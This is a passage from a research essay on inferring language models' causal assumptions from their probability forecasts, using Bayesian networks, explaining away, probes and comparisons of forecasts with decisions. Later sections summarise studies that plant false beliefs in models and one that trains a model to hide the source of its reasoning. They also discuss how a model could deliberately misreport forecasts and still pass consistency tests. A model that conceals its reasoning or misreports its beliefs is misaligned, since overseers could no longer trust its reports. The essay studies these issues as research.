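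P(C₁|E, C₂) = 0.928 / (0.928 + 0.64) = 0.59

The drop of 0.30 is an example of explaining away, the same effect that made a drought less likely after news of bad seed. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives the general condition that one cause must matter less once the other is present. Here urbanisation makes high mobility 8.2 times as likely without C₂ but only 1.45 times as likely with it. If an effect needs both causes together, finding one can instead make the other more likely.

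The experiments below use eleven questions about such a graph. In this example, the network answers them as follows:

| Asked about | Already known | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| E | neither cause present | 0.10 |
| E | only C₂ present | 0.64 |
| E | both causes present | 0.93 |
| C₁ | C₂ absent | 0.50 |
| C₁ | C₂ present | 0.50 |
| C₁ | E present, C₂ absent | 0.89 |
| C₁ | E present | 0.70 |
| C₁ | E present, C₂ present | 0.59 |
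| C₁ | E absent, C₂ absent | 0.17 |
| C₁ | E absent | 0.17 |
| C₁ | E absent, C₂ present | 0.17 |

The leak, the two strengths and the shared probability of the causes determine all eleven answers, and four of the answers are enough to recover these four parameters. The top row gives b = 0.10, the next gives m₂ = 1 − 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.60, the third gives m₁ = 1 − 0.072 / 0.36 = 0.80, and either answer of 0.50 gives the probability of a cause. Researchers can use the other seven answers to check whether the network describes the forecaster. Real answers contain errors, so researchers fit the parameters to all eleven by minimising the sum of the squared differences between the answers and the network's predictions.

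The two answers of 0.50 have to be equal because the two causes are independent when the effect is unknown. A forecaster who answers 0.60 when C₂ is present and 0.45 when it is absent commits a Markov violation, which no choice of the four numbers can reproduce.

### The same questions for students and models

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Hanna Dettki, Charley Wu and Bob Rehder put these questions to more than 20 language models. They compared the results with answers that Rehder and Michael Waldmann had collected from 48 students at New York University. The questions came with stories about sociology, the weather or the economy, each naming two causes that could independently produce an effect. The stories gave no base rates or causal strengths, so the questions had no correct answer, and responses depended on each model's or student's own assumptions.

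The models answered on a scale from 0 to 100 under eight conditions, which varied whether the names were meaningful or random strings of characters, whether the prompt contained irrelevant text, and whether the answer included written reasoning. To test the fit, the researchers set the network's parameters using ten of the questions, predicted the answer to the eleventh, and repeated this for each question. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average answer.

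Dettki reports that, on the stories with meaningful names, the students scored 0.94 and the median model scored 0.93 without reasoning and 0.94 with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.99. The lowest score without reasoning was 0.28, from the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the lowest score with reasoning was 0.69.

The students explained away only weakly, by 0.09. Of 30 models, 27 explained away to some extent, and 24 did so more than the students. Most models treated the causes as independent, as the prompt described them, while the students did not. Eight models had Markov violations of more than 0.05 when they answered without reasoning. Reasoning reduced the violations in most of these models but increased them in some others.

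Most models also gave less weight to unmentioned causes than the students did. The models that explained away strongly and did not violate the Markov condition had leaks between 0 and 0.1 and causal strengths between 0.75 and 0.99. Models that explained away weakly or violated the Markov condition had leaks between 0.15 and 0.62 and causal strengths between 0.25 and 0.82.

### Whether the students were wrong

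The students' weak explaining away may be consistent with a high leak, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the models reasoned better. If the leak b is 0.4 and both strengths are 0.5, the probability of urbanisation given high mobility is 0.64 when C₂ is absent and 0.55 when it is present, a drop of 0.09, the same as the students'. Someone who thinks that high mobility has many other causes should hardly change their estimate of urbanisation when they learn that interest in religion is low.

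A high leak can't explain the students' Markov violations, but a different graph might. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of jogging, which improves fitness and causes weight loss. A person who knows that cycling also affects both will still expect fitness and weight loss to go together after learning whether someone jogs. This is correct on a graph that includes cycling. In one experiment they review, people considered two effects of the same cause, such as wearing sunglasses and long sleeves in a sunny place. When strong sunlight explained both effects, learning that one was absent lowered the judged probability of the other from 76% to 67%. When the sleeves were for protection against malaria instead, the probability fell only from 75% to 72%.

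Part of the gap between students and models may come from the slider the students used, which started at 50 and could have pulled their answers towards the middle. In the worked example, a pull of the size used earlier for the Bayesian Sampler (0.8 × θ + 0.1) would raise the apparent leak from 0.10 to 0.18 and reduce explaining away from 0.30 to 0.24.

The prompts also didn't specify whether to count unmentioned causes, as Dettki, Wu and Rehder acknowledge. A model may have assumed that the listed causes were the only ones, which would make a low leak sensible. In a real forecast, that assumption could be a serious mistake. A model that considers only droughts and bad seed would put the chance of crop failure close to zero when neither occurs, although pests and floods also ruin crops. An analyst could ask every question twice, first telling the model to consider only the listed causes and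 then telling it to consider everything it knows. If the leak rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the lower figure reflected how the model interpreted the task, and the higher one is a better guide to its view of the world.

### Irrelevant text and older models

The irrelevant text consisted of filler or sentences from one of the other stories. It made the fits worse, especially when random strings replaced the names. Many models also explained away less, and Markov violations became more common. Written reasoning largely restored explaining away, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers under all eight conditions. The students never saw the irrelevant text or the random names, so there are no human results for comparison. However, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that small, superficial changes caused both people and language models to make errors on everyday causal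 questions. For example, people reasoned more accurately about the direction of someone north of Chicago than of someone north of a painting.

An earlier study of four models, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025), had more mixed results. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro instead judged that, given the effect, the presence of one cause made the other more likely. They also had larger Markov violations than the students. Their answers correlated with the fitted network's at 0.73 and 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the students and almost 0.9 for the other two models.

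This pattern looks like association, in which anything connected with high mobility makes everything else connected with it more likely. The mutation sampler, a model of human judgment, may explain it. In this model, people imagine only a few cases, starting from one in which everything is present or everything is absent, so the causes seem to occur together. Adding this process reduced the average error from 19 to 14 points (out of 100) for GPT-3.5 and from 23 to 18 for Gemini Pro, but did not help with GPT-4o.

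The 2025 study also used the logistic function instead of the noisy-OR, because it fitted those answers better. This puts the strengths on a different scale, but the implied probabilities are still comparable. At the average fitted values, the chance of the effect with neither cause present is about 23% for the students and 2% for GPT-4o, so the low weight on unmentioned causes doesn't depend on the noisy-OR.

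The choice of formula can still matter a great deal. In the earlier example with bad seed, we can use the noisy-OR to calculate the chance of crop failure with both causes from the chances with neither cause and with each cause alone. The result is 0.79, but the example used 0.96. The noisy-OR would therefore fit this forecaster's answers badly, even though the forecaster has the right graph.

The 2025 fits also give some evidence that the models added their own assumptions. The strengths of the two causes in a story differed by 0.12 for the average student and by at least 0.45 for every model, although the prompt did not specify these differences. Dettki and colleagues conclude that the models used what they knew about economics, sociology and the weather, while the students treated the stories more abstractly.

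### Drawing out a prior over causal strengths

An older method estimates a model's prior, meaning the causal strengths it expects before it sees any data. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted this method from experiments on people. They gave GPT-4 the number of DNA fragments with an active gene among 16 exposed to a protein and among 16 unexposed. GPT-4 then estimated the strength of the protein and of the background causes. The researchers used the noisy-OR to simulate new results from these estimates, and GPT-4 made new estimates from those results in the next round. For example, a background strength of 0.3 and a protein strength of 0.7 would on average give about 5 active genes among the unexposed fragments and 13 among the exposed ones. The researchers ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each.

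If the model samples its estimates from the correct Bayesian posterior, the chains converge to its prior. Strengths drawn from the prior produce data with the frequencies that the prior implies. The average of the posteriors over such data is the prior, so a chain that has reached the prior stays there.

The estimates settled after seven or eight rounds and looked similar to people's. But they added little when Zhu and Griffiths used them to predict GPT-4's answers to separate causal questions. For causes that promote an effect, the predictions correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a prior in which all strengths are equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the figures were 0.79 and 0.72.

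Cui and Yu (2025) showed in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that the method can seem to find a prior that the model doesn't have. In a version with coin flips, GPT-4 had seemed to expect coins that almost always land on the same side. But a model that just repeats the observed frequency would produce the same result. After seeing 7 heads in 10 flips, it answers 70%, and the next 10 flips, simulated at that rate, give a slightly different number of heads. The number drifts from round to round until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays.

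Varying the starting point of the chains distinguishes the two explanations. If the model only repeats frequencies, 70% of the chains that start with 7 heads end with all heads, whereas with a real prior the starting point would not affect where the chains end. GPT-4o mini failed this test and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed it. Cui and Yu did not test causal strengths, but a model that repeated frequencies there would also drift towards the extremes, and so would appear to assume that causes always work or never do.

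### Filling in the tables of published networks

Dettki's stories involve only three variables. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, used 80 published Bayesian networks with 5 to 50 variables, on subjects from medicine to engineering. They gave GPT-4o and three other models each variable's direct causes and asked for every entry in its probability table. The models gave the probability of each possible value separately, and the researchers divided the answers by their total, so 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 became 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25.

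They compared the results with the published tables using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is a published probability and q is the model's. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match. For a whole network, it is the sum of the rows' divergences, each weighted by how often that row's combination of causes occurs. Suppose the published probability of a crop failure given a drought is 0.60 and the model gives 0.50. That row has a divergence of 0.020, and a drought has a probability of 0.30, so the error adds 0.006 to the total. If droughts had a probability of 0.02, it would add only 0.0004. A model can therefore score well even if its probabilities given rare conditions are badly wrong.

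The models' tables were closer to the published ones than the best uninformed baseline, which made every value equally likely. When the researchers replaced the variable names with random ones, the answers were hardly better than random numbers, so the models were clearly using what the names meant. Asking for a whole row at once was less accurate than asking for each probability separately, and written reasoning made no difference.

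Token probabilities did worse than random numbers. This fits Wagner and Abend's argument, because the prompt asked only for the most probable value.

Tables estimated from simulated data needed at least 30 cases to match the models' typical score. That is few for a large network, since a variable with five yes-or-no causes has 32 rows in its table. Combining GPT-4o's answers with three cases worked better than using 30 cases alone. *ANCHOR* (2026) builds on this work by having a model supply the probabilities for a new graph in each situation, with hidden variables to account for links between the factors.

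Unlike the eleven questions, this method can't reveal that a model's assumptions differ from the graph. The answers only fill in the tables, so, like the five numbers for the drought network, they can't conflict with the graph. A model could fill in every table for D → F → S while assuming that drought also affects prices through hoarding, because the tables don't include P(S|D).

### Estimating the size of effects

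Many causal questions concern amounts, such as how much income rises with age. Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-LLM-SCM*, asked four models for equations of the form

Y = β₀ + β₁ × X₁ + β₂ × X₂ + … + noise

where each coefficient β is the change in Y when a cause increases by one unit. They used seven published networks and ran each model 25 times on each one.

An equation can sound reasonable and still have absurd implications. For yearly income in units of $10,000, one model proposed −10 + 1.5 × age + 8 × home ownership, and explained that people earn more with experience and that homeowners tend to be better off. The signs of the coefficients are plausible, but the equation gives a 40-year-old renter an income of $500,000. It still passed the automatic check, which only required incomes between zero and $5 million.

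No model was consistently the best. In a network about food security, GPT-5.4 nearly always ranked a variable's causes correctly by strength of effect, while two Llama models never did. The three larger models gave different coefficients in repeated runs, even with randomness turned off. GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning, so these results probably understate what it can do.

Yamaoka and colleagues also added false arrows, one at a time, to a network about credit card spending. A model with fixed causal assumptions could give a false arrow a coefficient of zero and leave the other coefficients unchanged. The estimates of three models moved further from the published values each time. GPT-5.4's estimates moved closer, in one case reducing the distance from 1.96 to 0.90, which is just as hard to explain if its assumptions were fixed. The prompt described every variable with an arrow as a direct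 cause, which gave the models some reason to treat the false links as real.

### What a good fit leaves open

In all of these studies, the prompt or the experimenter supplied the graph. A good fit therefore shows only that a model's answers are consistent with that graph, not that the model would have assumed the graph on its own or uses it to compute its answers.

Even a high R² may be weak evidence of which graph fits best. The eleven answers in the table above come from a graph with two causes of one effect, but a network with the arrows reversed, so that E causes both C₁ and C₂, can come close to many of them. In one such network, E has a probability of 0.60, and C₁ and C₂ each have a probability of 0.73 with E and 0.17 without it. This network gives 0.14, 0.68 and 0.97 for the three questions about E, where the right answers are 0.10, 0.64 and 0.93. It gets the most important questions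 wrong, because it has no explaining away and makes C₁ and C₂ dependent, yet its R² over all eleven answers is 0.89. That R² isn't strictly comparable with the scores on held-out questions, but it shows that most of the variation comes from features the two graphs share. Explaining away and Markov violations are much better evidence about the graph than the overall fit.

An analyst can also remove the causal statements from the prompt, leaving only the names of the three variables. The model would answer the same eleven questions, and the analyst would fit each of the 25 possible graphs to its answers. If the original graph still fitted best, the model would probably have assumed something like it without being given the causal statements. Some graphs would fit equally well because they are Markov equivalent, so the analyst would also need questions about interventions to distinguish them.

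Ambuehl and colleagues describe a similar experiment with people by Ambuehl and Huang. After 100 rounds of experience with three yes-or-no variables, participants estimated the effects of every possible intervention and also drew a causal graph. Their estimates were about three times closer to the best weighted mixture of graphs than random answers were, although much of the variation remained unexplained. The graphs they drew predicted neither these estimates nor their later choices. A researcher who took those drawings as given would have measured the strength of links that the participants didn't use.

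## Whether stated forecasts show what the model relies on internally

Three different systems could each give all the forecasts in the drought example. One stores a long list of questions and answers, and returns 0.50 when asked for the probability of a price spike given a drought. Another stores only the network's five numbers and calculates the 0.50 by way of the harvest each time. A third repeats economists' published forecasts for the region. An analyst would infer the same causal graph from all three, but only the second system uses that graph to produce its forecasts, while for the other two the graph is just a short summary of their answers.

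This is an example of underdetermination, where the evidence fits several explanations equally well. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) connects it to the Rashomon effect, where many different models can do equally well at one prediction task. Coherent answers to thousands of unusual questions would make a stored list of answers implausible, because a model can't have memorised answers to questions nobody has asked. But such answers would not rule out a collection of shortcuts, each good enough for one type of question.

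A change in circumstances is more revealing. Suppose farmers switch to a hardier wheat, which lowers the chance of crop failure in a drought from 0.60 to 0.20. The network needs one new number and then gives

P(S|D) = 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.30

The stored list still gives 0.50, and so does the system that repeats economists, until one of them publishes a new forecast.

### What good decisions prove about a causal model

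Behaviour can sometimes prove that a system has causal knowledge. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) showed that an agent must have learned its environment's causal graph and probabilities if it decides well under a wide enough range of changes to that environment.

Decisions can reveal probabilities, as in the case of a grain merchant who gains $6 a sack if prices spike and loses $4 if they don't. Buying pays only if the chance of a spike is above 0.40. An observer announces a lottery that will destroy the crops with probability q and otherwise freeze prices by decree. If the merchant thinks that destroying the crops gives a 70% chance of a spike, the overall chance is 0.70 × q, and the merchant starts buying when q passes 0.57. The observer, who sees only whether the merchant buys, can recover the 70% by dividing 0.40 by 0.57. A merchant who believed in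 the reversed chain, from prices to harvests, would never buy, because destroying the crops would leave the chance of a spike at 0.325. The proof uses such switching points, found for many mixtures of interventions, to reconstruct the whole network.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The agent makes a single decision with a known payoff, and the decision does not change the parts of the environment that affect the payoff.
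- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities.
- The environment's variables include all their common causes, although the agent need not observe them all.
- The observer knows what the agent would do under every "local" intervention on any variable, and under every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable's value without regard to the other variables.
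- The agent knows which change has occurred, and its decision is the best one or close to it.

Perfect decisions determine the graph and the probabilities of everything that influences the payoff, except in rare cases where effects cancel exactly. If the decisions are slightly worse, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong and some weak arrows may be missing.

Ordinary forecasts come nowhere near meeting these conditions. They describe one unchanged environment, which, as Richens and Everitt also note, is generally not enough to determine the direction of causation. Questions about interventions would help. If a model gave the right probability of every event under every intervention, analysts could work out the causal graph from its answers without a theorem. But analysts ask only a few such questions, and nobody can check the answers for real droughts. In the Freeciv games, where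 researchers could check the answers, unaided models generally did worse than a prediction of no effect.

### Agents with goals that take many steps

A second theorem drops the requirement that the agent cope with changes to its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can achieve goals with several steps, such as fixing a machine by making repairs in the right order. It defines a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

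The environment must have finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and its probabilities must stay fixed. The agent must succeed at every goal of up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. An observer offers it choices between two incompatible goals, and each choice indicates which goal is more likely to succeed. The choices determine every transition probability P with an error of at most

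√(2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)))

For P = 0.60 and δ = 0.10, the bound is 0.73 for two-step goals, which is too loose to be useful, and 0.07 for 101-step goals. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the method also worked well for agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model, because its choices are compatible with any transition probability between 0 and 1. A forecaster who answers separate questions has no multi-step goals either. Its answers do state probabilities, unlike the agent's choices, but the theorem gives no reason to think that they come from an accurate model. Language models that carry out long tasks are closer to what the theorem describes, but it would then apply to the environment they work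 in, such as a company's software, and not to grain markets.

Even perfect transition probabilities leave some causal questions open. If an agent sees the harvest and food prices only once a year, it can plan perfectly without knowing which of the two affects the other within that year. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that can't observe everything.

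Neither theorem shows how an agent reaches its decisions. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous, and that in some uses even a rule for choosing actions implicitly contains one. In that sense, a long enough list of stored answers would also contain a world model.

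The theorems also don't separate an agent's assumptions from the facts, because both recover the true environment from an agent that performs well in it. An analyst studying implicit assumptions wants the model's own view, including its mistakes. Richens and colleagues show that their method recovers this view if the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own world model. But this result assumes that the agent has a world model and follows it, which is what the analyst wants to find out.

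### Accurate predictions from the wrong structure

Good predictions can be weak evidence of what a model relies on internally. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, any column with space left is a legal move. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, but if the grid has 1,000 rows, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

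Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use this example to introduce a stricter test, which checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. They trained small models on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models' next turn was legal almost every time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route on 97% of new journeys. Yet that model scored only 0.10 out of 1 on the stricter test. They also drew the street map that best fitted another model's directions, and it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

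These faults hurt the model's performance when conditions changed. When random detours replaced 1% of the turns, the proportion of valid journeys produced by the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. A model trained on random wandering could handle far more detours, probably because its training data covered more of the map.

Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested what a model learns from a small amount of new data. They trained a model on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, and it predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on each planet. If the model had organised its predictions around Newton's laws, learning to predict the force should have been easy, because the force follows from the masses and the distance. The model predicted the forces poorly, and the formula that best described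 its predictions differed for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five formulas left out distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The model may still have learned general regularities about orbits, as Kepler did when he predicted them accurately from ellipses without any concept of gravitational force. A forecaster could likewise predict food prices well from past patterns, then go wrong when hardier wheat changes the link between droughts and harvests. The orbit and taxi models are also small and weren't trained on textbooks, so their results are only a warning about what might happen in language models.

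The test of equivalent histories still applies here. If the harvest screens off drought from prices, then after a crop failure caused by drought and an equally severe one caused by bad seed, the model should give the same forecasts for food prices and for everything that depends only on them. An analyst could write many such pairs of histories and compare the model's forecasts. A model that merely associates the word "drought" with expensive food would give different forecasts for the two histories.

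### Whether decisions agree with stated probabilities

Another way to check a model's forecasts is to compare them with its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models short descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate session, the models had to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. The study tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout.

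If a model's stated probability reflects everything it has worked out about a patient, then among patients given the same probability, its diagnoses should be unrelated to who is actually ill. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses some of them with it. The disease should be equally common among those it diagnoses and those it doesn't. If 45% of the diagnosed patients and 20% of the others turn out to be ill, the model based its decisions on information that the stated probability left out.

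All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though the failures were small for most models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5% to 6% on average for both versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. Some of this reduction may come from noise in the stated probabilities. If a model's internal estimate is 34% but it writes 30%, a decision made in a fresh session acts as a second measurement of that estimate, so it adds information even if the statement and the decision both come from the same estimate.

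The other test checked whether decisions moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly didn't in one (Llama on fever). The remaining six were compatible with a weaker version of the requirement.

Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, its behaviour matches that of some nearly rational decision-maker who holds the stated beliefs. They call this "closer to failing to falsify the belief report" than to proving it. They also checked whether the models' stated probabilities obeyed the law of total probability, and found that the models whose decisions matched their statements were not necessarily the ones that obeyed it. Coherence tests alone therefore can't show whether a model's decisions follow its forecasts.

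The study tested single probabilities, but the same approach would work for causal links. In a fresh session, a researcher could ask the model to divide a budget for preventing price spikes between irrigation and enforcing fines for hoarding grain. If the model's forecasts fit the harvest explanation but it puts most of the money into enforcement, the forecasts have left out an assumption that affects its decisions.

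### Measurements from inside the model

A model can give consistent answers without having a stable internal state. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models secretly choose one of ten numbers and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they copied the conversation and asked the copy which number the model had chosen. GPT-4o's answers never contradicted each other, but the number its copies named changed on 43% of turns. The model probably never fixed on a number, since nothing in the conversation recorded one, and made up a suitable choice whenever someone asked. A model that gives coherent forecasts within one session could likewise be making up its view of the grain market with each question.

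Researchers can also try to read beliefs from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Dies and colleagues got their probability estimates from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the activations whether a statement is true, false or neither. They applied it to single statements about city locations, medicines and word meanings, and to their "Given x, P" conditionals. In each of the 12 models, at most 0.21% of the pairs in any subject fit a single probability distribution exactly. But the changes needed to make a pair coherent were typically small, at 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for word meanings.

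The exact test is very strict. The rules for conditionals imply that if x has a 2% chance of being false, the probability that "Given x, P" is true must be no higher than that of P alone and at most 2 percentage points lower. Small errors in the probe would break this rule even if the model were perfectly coherent. The distances are therefore more informative than the failure rate, and they suggest approximate coherence on simple factual claims, though nobody has shown the same for forecasts.

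A more basic limit of probes is that the model may not use the information they extract from its activations. Vafa and colleagues note that when several descriptions of the world can be recovered from the same activations, a standard probe can't identify which one the model relies on. Dies and colleagues describe their values as estimates, not direct observations of the model's beliefs, but they did find some connection with behaviour. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, beliefs that scored as less stable on their measure moved more when a user disagreed than equally strong beliefs that scored as more stable. In most of the 36, the difference could have been chance.

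### Changing one belief and checking the linked forecasts

A stronger test is to change one of the model's beliefs and check whether its other forecasts move as the inferred graph predicts. For example, an analyst could train a model to believe that the region's farmers have planted the hardier wheat. The table shows how three kinds of forecaster should react. The forecaster who expects hoarding has the same harvest probabilities as the one who believes in the chain.

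| Forecast | Chain | Chain plus hoarding | Stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price spike given drought | 0.50 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.50 | unchanged |
| Price spike given crop failure | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.70 → 0.61 | unchanged |
| Drought given crop failure | 0.72 → 0.46 | 0.72 → 0.46 | unchanged |

The middle row changes for the hoarding forecaster because fewer of the remaining crop failures come with a drought. The analyst can write down all these numbers before the experiment, and the model can't have memorised them. An inferred graph only has to fit answers the model has already given. Mentioning the wheat in the prompt would make the test weaker, since it might lead the model to take the harvest into account when it normally wouldn't.

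No published study seems to have run this experiment on linked probability forecasts. In the closest study, *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 24 false beliefs, one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then asked the model about matters that depend on the belief, such as safety rules in commercial kitchens or a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the belief itself.

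Training a model on thousands of invented documents that took a false fact for granted was the most effective way to make the model believe it. The belief affected answers to questions several steps removed from the fact, and it usually survived arguments against it and instructions to reason from first principles. A convincing prompt also affected related answers, but the model often dropped the belief when challenged. Editing the model's parameters directly worked poorly throughout. Some implanted beliefs affected only some tasks. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

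These results show that a changed belief can spread to related answers. They don't show that it spreads by the right amount, because another model judged only whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The invented documents were also based on detailed descriptions of a world where the false fact was true. Those descriptions included some of the fact's consequences, so training may have taught some related answers directly. The documents in the wheat experiment should therefore never mention food prices.

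Earlier research on "ripple effects" tested mostly logical links. *PropMEND* (2025) describes a benchmark with six kinds of follow-up question. If an edit gives Anna a new brother, for example, she must also become his sister. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls such logical consequences the hardest kind for edited models. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) finds that the spread of an edit varies with how the model stores the facts involved, and that edits also change facts that should stay the same. If P(S|D) did not change in the wheat experiment, the editing method could be the cause. The analyst would first have to confirm that the model's forecasts of crop failure had changed, and would need a control model trained on an unrelated false fact.

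Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, avoided the expense of training a new model for every belief by training one small Qwen model to treat any statement inside a special tag as part of its existing knowledge. On simple questions about facts outside its training, the share of answers that followed the tagged fact without citing it rose from 9% to 86% as the number of training facts grew to 10,000. Using a tool that translates the model's activations into words, they also found little sign that the model was treating these facts as false.

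With such a model, an analyst could change hundreds of beliefs and measure how each change affects every forecast. But the implanted beliefs were easier to overturn by contradiction than those from separate training. They were also weaker for events after the end of the model's training data, which are the cases most like forecasting.

Even a perfect match with the table would show only that the price forecast depends on what the model has learned about harvests, not that the model represents the harvest each time it makes the forecast. To test that, researchers would have to change the representation itself. Richens and Everitt describe such an experiment on a small model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers altered the model's internal record of the board, and its predicted moves changed to suit the altered position. For crop failures, researchers would first have to find a representation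 to alter.

### What written reasoning adds

When a model reasons before it answers, its reasoning often includes a causal mechanism. For example, it may write that a drought will hurt the harvest, but that prices should rise only a little because the region has large grain reserves. The analyst can then ask about the variables in this reasoning, including some that the original questions left out, such as the reserves. The repair experiments with GPT-5.1 suggested that the reasoning can also contain information missing from the numerical forecasts.

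But the reasoning may leave out what produced the answer. Sutradhar and Roger cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues that found this, and one of their own experiments shows that training can cause it. They rewarded their model for acting on the tagged fact without naming the tag as its source, either in its answer or in its reasoning. After training, the model still acted on the fact but mentioned the tag less often, even on types of question the training had not covered. The researchers trained for this omission deliberately, but any training that rewards reasoning for how it reads could have a similar effect. They warn that their measure of belief became less trustworthy because they had trained the model to do well on it.

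An analyst can test whether a forecast depends on the model's written reasoning by changing that reasoning. Suppose the model writes that a drought will cut the harvest by half. The analyst replaces "by half" with "by a twentieth", lets the model continue from there and records the new forecast. If the forecast falls sharply, the model uses the text, but if it hardly changes, the sentence about the harvest probably had little effect. This result applies only to forecasts with written reasoning, and the model may produce a quick forecast in another way.

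### Whether a model has beliefs to find

Researchers disagree about whether a language model's answers reflect anything that should be called belief. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that language models can never be ideally rational. They choose words according to how likely each is to come next, and he argues that predictions made this way must be incoherent, which leaves the models open to a Dutch book. The experiments on separate sessions fit this conclusion. However, Wagner and Abend point out that a stated probability need not equal the probability of any word. And GPT-OSS-120B came close to perfect coherence when it answered all the questions about a stock at once.

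*BASIL*, the study of sycophancy, defines a model's beliefs as the probability estimates elicited from it. It calls them "behavioral commitments" and makes no claim about internal states. It argues that if a model's visible estimates don't respond properly to evidence, the model can't support good decisions, however consistent its internal representations are.

Realists about belief think models can have beliefs, which their answers report more or less accurately. They can reply to Goldstein that people are incoherent too, yet nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Yamin and colleagues also allow that a decision-maker can sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. On this view, belief is a matter of degree. Slocum and colleagues measure a belief's depth by how widely it affects other answers, how well it survives challenge and how closely its internal representation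 resembles that of ordinary knowledge.

The choice between these views depends on what the analyst wants to know. An analyst deciding whether to trust a published set of forecasts can follow *BASIL*, because an expert can criticise the assumptions behind the numbers wherever they came from. But to predict what the model will say or do after farmers switch to hardier wheat, the analyst needs to know whether the assumption guides the model's answers. The tests of decisions and edited beliefs are relevant to that question even for people who prefer not to call the result a belief.

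A model could also misreport its forecasts on purpose. If it calculated every answer from a false network, its forecasts would be coherent, and the analyst would recover a clear graph of assumptions that the model doesn't hold. Comparing forecasts with decisions would catch careless deception, but Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could misreport and still pass their tests.

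Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a predictor only to explain a fixed set of data, and never rewarding it for the effects of its forecasts, so that it has no motive to deceive. The data would separate established facts from what people have merely claimed, so that the predictor would not learn to imitate what people say. They argue that this would make coordinated deception very unlikely, but the argument depends on assumptions about training, and they have not yet specified a method for labelling the data. A predictor that is honest in their sense can also be mistaken, so its causal assumptions could still be wrong.
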